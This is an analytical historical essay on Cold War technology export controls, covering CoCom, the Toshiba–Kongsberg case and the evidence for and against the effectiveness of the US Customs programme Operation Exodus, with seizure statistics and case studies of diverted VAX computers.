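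The scandal broke in 1987 and led to stricter enforcement. Japan barred Toshiba Machine from exporting to communist countries for a year, which cost it an estimated $100 million in sales. Norway closed Kongsberg's trading company. *West Tightens Technology-Export Rules But Shortens List of Controlled Products* (Lachica and Browning, 1988) reported that Japan raised the maximum prison term for violations from one year to five and planned to double its trade ministry's screening staff to 103. At Versailles in January 1988, CoCom's members agreed in general to shorten the list of controlled products and spend more on enforcing the remaining controls, as the 1987 panel had urged.

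An American government paper released by the CIA argued that such cooperation would achieve more than mandatory trade sanctions. Congress took a harder line in its 1988 trade act, which required that firms convicted of selling CoCom-listed goods to controlled countries without a licence lose access to the American market for two to five years.

In *The Cold War History of Export Controls*, Galeev and Sastry draw on CoCom's failures to argue that governments cannot enforce controls on artificial intelligence chips unless they can track goods after they leave the factory. They support the idea of a chip registry. CoCom's record supports their argument for goods diverted through third countries, which governments often lost track of. The argument fits the Toshiba–Kongsberg case less well, because the sellers knew where the machines were and specialists were at the factory to install the computers.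 The sellers lied about what the machines could do and who would use them, so a registry would have helped only if independent inspectors had checked the entries.

### What the 70 per cent figure can show

The National Academies panel reported a Soviet estimate that about 70 per cent of the items acquired in the West in 1976–1980 were subject to export controls. It added that the share was apparently much the same in 1981–1985, when controls were tighter. This seems to show that the tightening failed.

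The share of acquired items that were under export control cannot show whether tighter controls kept technology from the Soviet military, because it does not measure how many items the collectors obtained. Suppose they acquired 1,000 items in the first period, 700 of them controlled, and 500 in the second, 350 of them controlled. The share would be 70 per cent in both periods, although the Soviet Union obtained half as many controlled items in the second.

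The constant share would still be some evidence that the controls weren't working if they were meant to stop listed goods in particular. If they had cut the number of controlled items obtained from 700 to 350 and left the other 300 items unaffected, the controlled share would have fallen to 54 per cent (350 of 650). But governments were also adding goods to the list, which could hide such a reduction. If they had listed 105 of those 300 items and the collectors had obtained them anyway, 455 of the 650 items would have been controlled, which is 70 per cent again.

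The source of the later figure is a more serious problem. The panel gave no reference for it, but it probably came from the 1985 white paper by the Office of the Secretary of Defense, where the corresponding statement is much narrower. That statement covers only the acquisitions that Soviet officials judged most significant for military research, and describes them as "probably" controlled, classified or otherwise restricted. The total would include stolen secret documents, although export controls do not stop espionage. The paper also gives a single percentage for both five-year plans, so it does not compare the two periods.

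The paper appeared in September 1985, before the second plan had ended, and covers that plan only "so far". Vetrov had stopped reporting in 1982. If the figure is based on his documents, most of its evidence for the second plan dates from 1981, before the first high-level CoCom meeting. American intelligence may have had later sources, but the paper does not identify any. The figure is therefore weak evidence about controls that took effect between 1982 and 1985.

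The same doubt applies to the paper's statement that collectors fulfilled about 50 per cent more requirements a year in the early 1980s than in the late 1970s. If that is right, Soviet collection was growing. But according to the paper, the number of requirements also grew by about 15 per cent a year, enough to double in five years, so collectors could have obtained more each year while meeting a smaller share of what the ministries wanted.

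There is some evidence that the controls at least hindered the KGB. Chronik der Mauer, a German history site, reports that Vladimir Kryuchkov, the head of KGB foreign intelligence, told senior KGB staff in December 1983 that new resources were needed to buy high technology because of the measures CoCom had taken. Kryuchkov had a reason to stress the obstacles, since he was asking for a bigger budget, but he was speaking to colleagues who knew the work. His request also fits the 1987 panel's view that controls slowed the Soviet effort and raised its costs. If he got the resources, the KGB may have kept obtaining as much technology as before by spending more.

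In 1991, a new National Academies panel found that the Soviet collection effort had continued "unabated" in the second half of the 1980s and that diversion through third countries had continued through 1990. But it thought that better licensing, stiffer penalties and more careful manufacturers had limited direct illegal sales. These findings are compatible, because smugglers could turn to third countries when direct sales became riskier. They don't show how much technology Soviet collectors obtained.

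### Did the controls keep Soviet technology behind?

In 1987 the National Academies panel estimated that the Soviet Union was about 5 to 10 years behind the West in most dual-use technology and was not closing the gap. Supporters of the embargo could argue that it had contributed to this gap. Maurice Mountain, who had directed the Pentagon's export control work, estimated in 1978 that controls on electronics had contributed to an American lead of two to five years. The economist Philip Hanson concluded in 1981 that the embargo had "probably" been an important constraint on Soviet military development. Both judgements came before the reforms, so they are better evidence for having controls than for tightening them.

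The rival explanation is that Soviet industry made poor use of the technology it obtained, which Lind and Mastanduno consider perhaps the most important cause of the gap. Soviet factory managers had to meet production quotas, and installing new equipment could make them fall short. The managers of one chemical plant made British suppliers rewrite the instruction "open valve A" to specify using both hands and turning it three times counterclockwise. Copying also took so long that Western firms were often using newer technology by the time a Soviet plant was running.

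Soviet organisations also competed with one another for the same equipment, a kind of waste that better controls did not cause. Galeev and Sastry, drawing on Soviet archives, describe a truck factory, military plants, the state tourist agency and the Soviet Olympic Committee all pursuing the same IBM computer.

Microelectronics is harder to explain this way. The Pentagon calculated, partly from Vetrov's documents, that Soviet acquisitions had helped cut the American lead in this field from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years in the mid-1980s. If so, Soviet industry had absorbed a good deal of the technology that CoCom was trying to protect. However, the Pentagon had an interest in emphasising such losses, and the 1987 panel did not find that the gap was closing in general.

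The two explanations also overlap. A factory that struggles with new equipment needs training, spare parts and visits from the manufacturer, which are less likely to come with a smuggled machine. Kongsberg's sale included a five-year service agreement, which a buyer could hardly have obtained through a chain of front companies. Controls may have done the most good by cutting off this kind of help.

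In the summary of its report, *Balancing the National Interest*, the National Academies' 1987 panel found that most of the benefit of controls came from a fairly narrow range of goods, including very fast computers, precise test instruments and equipment for making advanced semiconductors. The panel thought that losing a few units of most products did little military harm, because copying a device such as an advanced chip depends on the manufacturing process behind it. It made an exception for "keystone" equipment, machines that make other products in quantity. The propeller mills were a clear example, since eight of them could serve a whole class of submarines.

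By 1991 the Soviet Union was at least 5 to 10 years behind in most key technologies, according to the later National Academies panel. In American government assessments, the United States led in 15 of 20 military-related fields in 1990, up from 13 in 1986. The tighter controls may have contributed, but so may faster Western innovation and the disruption of the Soviet economy under Gorbachev. The panel could not separate these causes, and no later source comparable to the Farewell papers had become public.

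## Did Operation Exodus stop smuggling from the United States?

CoCom's lists could only work if someone checked each country's exports. In the United States, Operation Exodus did much of this checking. The Customs Service began it in October 1981, probably without being prompted by Vetrov's documents. Customs officers stopped thousands of shipments and helped to break up several smuggling networks. Nobody measured the smuggling they missed, so it is unknown whether the operation reduced the amount of American technology reaching the Soviet Union. The best-documented cases suggest that tips and investigations did more to stop smuggling than searches at the ports.

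### How Exodus worked

Before Exodus, the United States made only token checks on outgoing cargo. The Christian Science Monitor's *US agencies vie in curbing exports* reported in May 1982 that Customs had tightened inspections at 22 ports. Officers were looking for critical items that Soviet industry could not make, for American products such as computer parts that were cheaper and better than Soviet ones, and for anything shipped in breach of sanctions, even if it was not going to the Soviet Union. That month, during the Falklands War, agents seized 32 aircraft engines bound for Argentina.

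GAO (1993), a review by Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office, describes how Customs checked exports. Exporters filed a declaration for almost every shipment. Inspectors used the declarations to choose which cargo to examine, for which they needed reasonable suspicion but no warrant. They could detain goods that appeared to need a licence while Customs checked. Customs headquarters could look up a licence number in the Commerce Department's database, but had to ask Commerce separately for a company's licensing history.

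Customs released the goods if the papers were in order. If it suspected a violation, it seized them, and it could later take ownership through forfeiture. Its agents could then pursue criminal charges or refer the case to Commerce, which alone could impose civil fines or ban a firm from exporting.

Customs officials told The Christian Science Monitor that the programme's real strength was tips from exporters, importers and foreign customs services. Patrick O'Brien, who directed customs investigations, said these tips had already "knocked out" three organisations set up solely to supply the Soviet bloc. In Cleveland, agents seized a Hewlett-Packard logic analyser, falsely labelled as a minicomputer, that was bound for East Germany through Austria.

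Customs had worked this way before Exodus. In June 1981 Dietmar Ulrichshofer, an electronics dealer in Vienna, opened a crate that should have held equipment for making semiconductors and found sand. Customs agents in Los Angeles had seized the equipment and refilled the crate. Prosecutors said that Ulrichshofer belonged to a network that had supplied the Soviet Union for three years, using false export licences and shipping through third countries.

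Exodus was a small part of the Customs budget. In March 1984 the commissioner of customs, William von Raab, proposed cutting $5 million from the operation for the next fiscal year. Senator Lloyd Bentsen complained that the budget would shrink it "by almost half". If he was referring to the same cut, Exodus cost a little over $10 million a year, less than 2 per cent of the Customs budget request. GAO put the cost of investigations alone at $33.4 million in fiscal 1988, at 1992 prices. That figure includes a share of overheads, so comparing it with the 1984 estimate does not show that spending had tripled. Agents spent 273 staff-years on Exodus in 1988, slightly under half of them on the category that covered most dual-use cases. By 1993 about 130 of the more than 6,000 customs inspectors worked on exports.

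### The commissioner's case for success

At the Senate Finance Committee hearing published as *Authorizations of Appropriations for the U.S. International Trade Commission* (1984), von Raab called Exodus "highly successful" and said that better training, intelligence and equipment would let Customs spend less on it. His main example was the recovery of two large shipments of advanced computers from West Germany and Sweden. His prepared statement gave the year's heroin seizures to the pound, but no totals for Exodus seizures or prosecutions.

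The Office of Technology Assessment reported 196 seizures worth $9 million in calendar 1981 and 765 worth about $56 million in fiscal 1982, the first year of Exodus. Customs cited the increase as a significant result, but it had begun inspecting far more cargo, so seizures would probably have risen even if smuggling had stayed the same.

The table combines the Office of Technology Assessment's figures for 1982 with GAO's for 1988 to 1992. The dual-use columns cover cases under the Export Administration Act, the main law on dual-use exports.

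| Fiscal year | Detentions, all Exodus | Seizures, all Exodus | Value seized, all Exodus | Detentions, dual-use | Seizures, dual-use | Value seized, dual-use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1982 | 2,481 | 765 | $55.7m | not separated | 683 | not separated |
| 1988 | 817 | 724 | $81.5m | 229 | 162 | $7.4m |
| 1989 | 1,536 | 1,427 | $105.8m | 414 | 325 | $11.8m |
| 1990 | 1,339 | 1,287 | $129.4m | 179 | 104 | $44.5m |
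| 1991 | 807 | 718 | $96.0m | 77 | 40 | $9.7m |
| 1992 | 791 | 689 | $52.6m | 99 | 53 | $3.3m |

Dual-use goods accounted for about nine in ten seizures in 1982, about two in ten in 1988 and fewer than one in ten in 1990. By then Exodus also covered weapons, sanctions against South Africa and other countries, and stolen vehicles. The overall totals for the later years are therefore a poor guide to how much Customs did to keep technology from the Soviet Union. Neither the totals nor the dual-use figures separate Soviet-bound shipments from those bound for other countries.

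The value of the seized goods is also erratic. Customs made about a third as many dual-use seizures in 1990 as in 1989, yet they were worth nearly four times as much. A few expensive machines could account for the difference.

### Lawful goods and weak technical knowledge

Exporters and some members of Congress complained that Exodus was delaying legal shipments. In fiscal 1982, 69 per cent of detentions, about 1,700, did not lead to seizures. The average detention lasted three to five days. Customs acknowledged the complaints and said better training and closer contact with Commerce's licensing staff would reduce the delays.

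Some of the seizures may not have stopped any smuggling. The Office of Technology Assessment could not tell how many involved real attempts at diversion and how many resulted from paperwork mistakes.

Commerce officials privately called Exodus a "showboat operation". Their department's figures gave some support to this criticism, since about 41 per cent of Commerce's detentions in 1982 ended in seizures. Commerce handled the licences, so its staff may have been better at recognising goods that needed a licence. But it detained fewer than a quarter as many shipments as Customs, and may have held only the most suspicious ones.

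Customs seems to have become more selective later. In 1988 it made 71 seizures for every 100 detentions of dual-use goods. By 1991 and 1992 the ratio had fallen to just over half, as governments were paying more attention to ordinary products that could help a country build weapons of mass destruction. A customs official told GAO that inspectors were finding it harder to judge which goods needed individual licences. Customs also moved its agents between kinds of work, so few specialised in exports for long.

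A mistaken search at Dulles airport, outside Washington, caused a diplomatic incident. Customs officers boarded an airliner belonging to Aeroflot, the Soviet state airline, and seized three crates. The Soviet government called this a "bandit operation", while the officers said they were enforcing the ban on high-technology sales. Time's *Halting strategic exports* reported that the crates held only common air navigation equipment, devices for measuring radiation and spare parts for a fertiliser factory, none of it under embargo. The case shows that a Soviet destination was weak evidence of an illegal cargo, though it cannot show how often inspectors were wrong.

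### The dispute between Customs and Commerce

The Commerce Department was legally the main enforcer of dual-use controls, but it also had to promote exports. In May 1982 Senate investigators found that it had only six inspectors and eight investigators for enforcement, and recommended giving the work to another agency. Senator Sam Nunn, whose staff had led the inquiry, said at the hearings that the problem "transcends any administration" (Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, *Transfer of United States High Technology to the Soviet Union*, 1982).

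Commerce responded by planning a 40 per cent increase in enforcement resources and opening two offices in California. It also hired Theodore Wu, the prosecutor in the Ulrichshofer case, to run enforcement. Wu accepted that cargo inspection had some value but thought investigations worked best when they began well before goods reached a port. By February 1983, according to Commerce, its enforcement office had led or first referred 16 of the 23 possible criminal cases sent to the Justice Department since the previous July. Commerce was defending its role at the time, but if its count is right, Exodus made many seizures without gaining a similar lead in criminal cases.

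Congress tried to settle the dispute in the Export Administration Amendments Act of 1985:

| Work | Customs | Commerce |
|---|---|---|
| Ports and borders | Searches, detains and seizes goods | Needs Customs' agreement to act |
| Elsewhere in the United States | Investigates crimes | Investigates crimes, and may search and seize |
| Abroad | Leads investigations | Checks buyers before licensing and goods after delivery |

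Commerce also kept control of licences and civil penalties. The law left both agencies investigating the same crimes, and they soon disagreed about its wording. Customs argued that a freight forwarder's premises could count as a port, while Commerce said Congress had meant only actual ports and borders. They also disagreed about whether Commerce's agents could investigate abroad.

The dispute over licensing records probably slowed inspections the most. Customs had wanted full access to Commerce's database since the early 1980s so inspectors could decide quickly whether an export was legal. Commerce objected that this would cost money, slow its computers and put confidential business information at risk. The two agencies did not agree to share licensing data daily until September 1993, almost twelve years after Exodus began.

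The rivalry between Customs and Commerce also damaged investigations. In early 1988 Customs complained that a Commerce agent's unauthorised phone call to a foreign company had compromised a case and allowed a diversion to go ahead. Commerce admitted that the call had broken its rules, but said the agent called because Customs was not answering inquiries. According to GAO, the agencies worked jointly on only 21 of the 108 dual-use cases that the Justice Department classed as significant between 1981 and 1992.

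Each agency doubted the other's competence, but federal prosecutors mostly saw little difference between them. Over four years, prosecutors accepted about a third of the cases or defendants that each agency referred.

### The VAX computers

The computers that von Raab cited in 1984 were VAX machines made by the American company Digital Equipment. Richard Mueller, the West German businessman behind the shipment, had been helping the Soviet Union obtain electronics for more than a decade. In 1981 the US government put him on a list of forbidden customers. According to Time, he still bought two VAX 11-780 computers and other equipment between 1981 and 1983. He got around the list by buying from Digital's West German subsidiary through Deutsche Integrated Time, a company he controlled.

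The shipment that made the case famous went through South Africa, where Digital delivered the equipment, and then by sea to northern Europe. *Computer probe* (1983), in New Zealand's The Press, reported that Swedish police and customs officers watched four crates in the port of Helsingborg in November 1983. Authorities seized equipment in Sweden and West Germany, and the United States got it back. Tech Monitor, citing the *New York Times*, reported that the Pentagon swapped the VAX machines seized in West Germany for an Air Force IBM computer, which it used to track export licences.

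Other machines probably did reach the Soviet Union. American officials assumed that the missing VAX computers had gone there, but Time reported that they could not prove it. According to the Computer History Museum's *VAX Russian clone documents*, officials from an unnamed government agency told Digital engineers that a diverted VAX-11/780 was running a Soviet SS-20 missile complex. Mueller had bought the same model, but the account does not connect the machine to him.

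Better inspections at American ports might not have stopped either route. An inspector would probably have seen a correctly labelled computer on its way to Digital's own subsidiary or to an approved customer in South Africa. The crime came later, when the computer was re-exported, and CoCom's controls on re-export were also weak. GAO had warned in 1982 of this limit to port inspections and of the difficulty of examining more than a fraction of a growing volume of cargo. Most of the material that Soviet collectors acquired was American in origin, and they obtained most of it through Western Europe and Japan, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

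Von Raab could still fairly claim some credit for the recovery, because Exodus included cooperation with foreign customs services. But the seizures depended on officers in Sweden and West Germany, and an American programme could not count on such help everywhere.

Smugglers abroad were also hard to prosecute. The Los Angeles Times' *The Untouchables* explains that most American extradition treaties were some 80 years old and covered crimes such as murder and robbery, but not illegal exports. West Germany refused to hand over Werner Bruchhausen, the head of the network to which Ulrichshofer allegedly belonged. In 1985 British customs officers detained him at Heathrow, and American prosecutors changed the charge to wire fraud so that Britain could extradite him. A court later sentenced him to 15 years in prison. American prosecutors indicted Charles McVey in 1983, but he had based his business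 in a Swiss free zone, where the laws that might have closed it did not apply. He allegedly kept selling technology to the Soviet Union for years before his arrest in Canada.

### Why seizures cannot measure leakage

GAO said it could not directly assess how well Customs and Commerce enforced the controls, because there were no data on the illegal exports they failed to detect. Without those data, an increase in seizures could reflect either better enforcement or more smuggling.

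When seizures rise, the number of shipments getting through may have fallen or risen. Suppose smugglers send out 200 shipments in one year and Customs seizes 100, then seizes 150 the next year. The number getting through falls from 100 to 50 if smugglers again send 200, but rises to 450 if they send 600. A fall in seizures is just as ambiguous, since smugglers may have given up or found a safer route.

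Exodus inspectors chose shipments that looked suspicious, so their results cannot be used to estimate how much of all outgoing cargo was illegal. Random inspections could have produced that estimate, but even they would have missed goods that left the country legally and became contraband in Europe.

Undetected exports occasionally came to light by accident. The Christian Science Monitor's *Soviet computer device siezed on return to US* describes a $70,000 system for enhancing photographs taken from aircraft and satellites, which had reached the Soviet Union illegally through Britain. Federal agents seized it in California after its Soviet owners sent it back to the manufacturer for repairs and an upgrade. It may have left the United States before Exodus began, so the case does not prove that the programme failed. Probably few smuggled machines were returned this way, however, and the number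 that stayed in the Soviet Union is unknown.

Smugglers were still trying to get technology out of the United States in the late 1980s. The Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988) reported the arrest in Miami of a man accused of trying to ship a $1.1 million VAX 8800 computer to Bulgaria. The investigation covered six American cities and eight foreign countries.

### The fall in prosecutions after 1990

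Customs' dual-use investigations produced 92 arrests, indictments and convictions in fiscal 1990 but 18 in fiscal 1992. The 1992 total consisted of six arrests, four indictments and eight convictions. GAO added the three categories together, so one defendant could be counted up to three times. Commerce's total fell less sharply, from 20 to 14.

Both agencies attributed the decline partly to the end of the Soviet bloc. CoCom relaxed its controls in 1990, so fewer exports needed a licence. Applications to Commerce fell from about 65,000 that year to 26,000 in 1992. Customs officials said they had also given dual-use cases less attention. The new controls often depended on who would use a product and for what purpose, which made violations harder to prosecute.

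The results for Exodus as a whole support this explanation. Total arrests rose from 249 in 1990 to 273 in 1992, and convictions stayed at 193. Customs was still catching people who broke export laws, but by then few of the cases involved dual-use technology.
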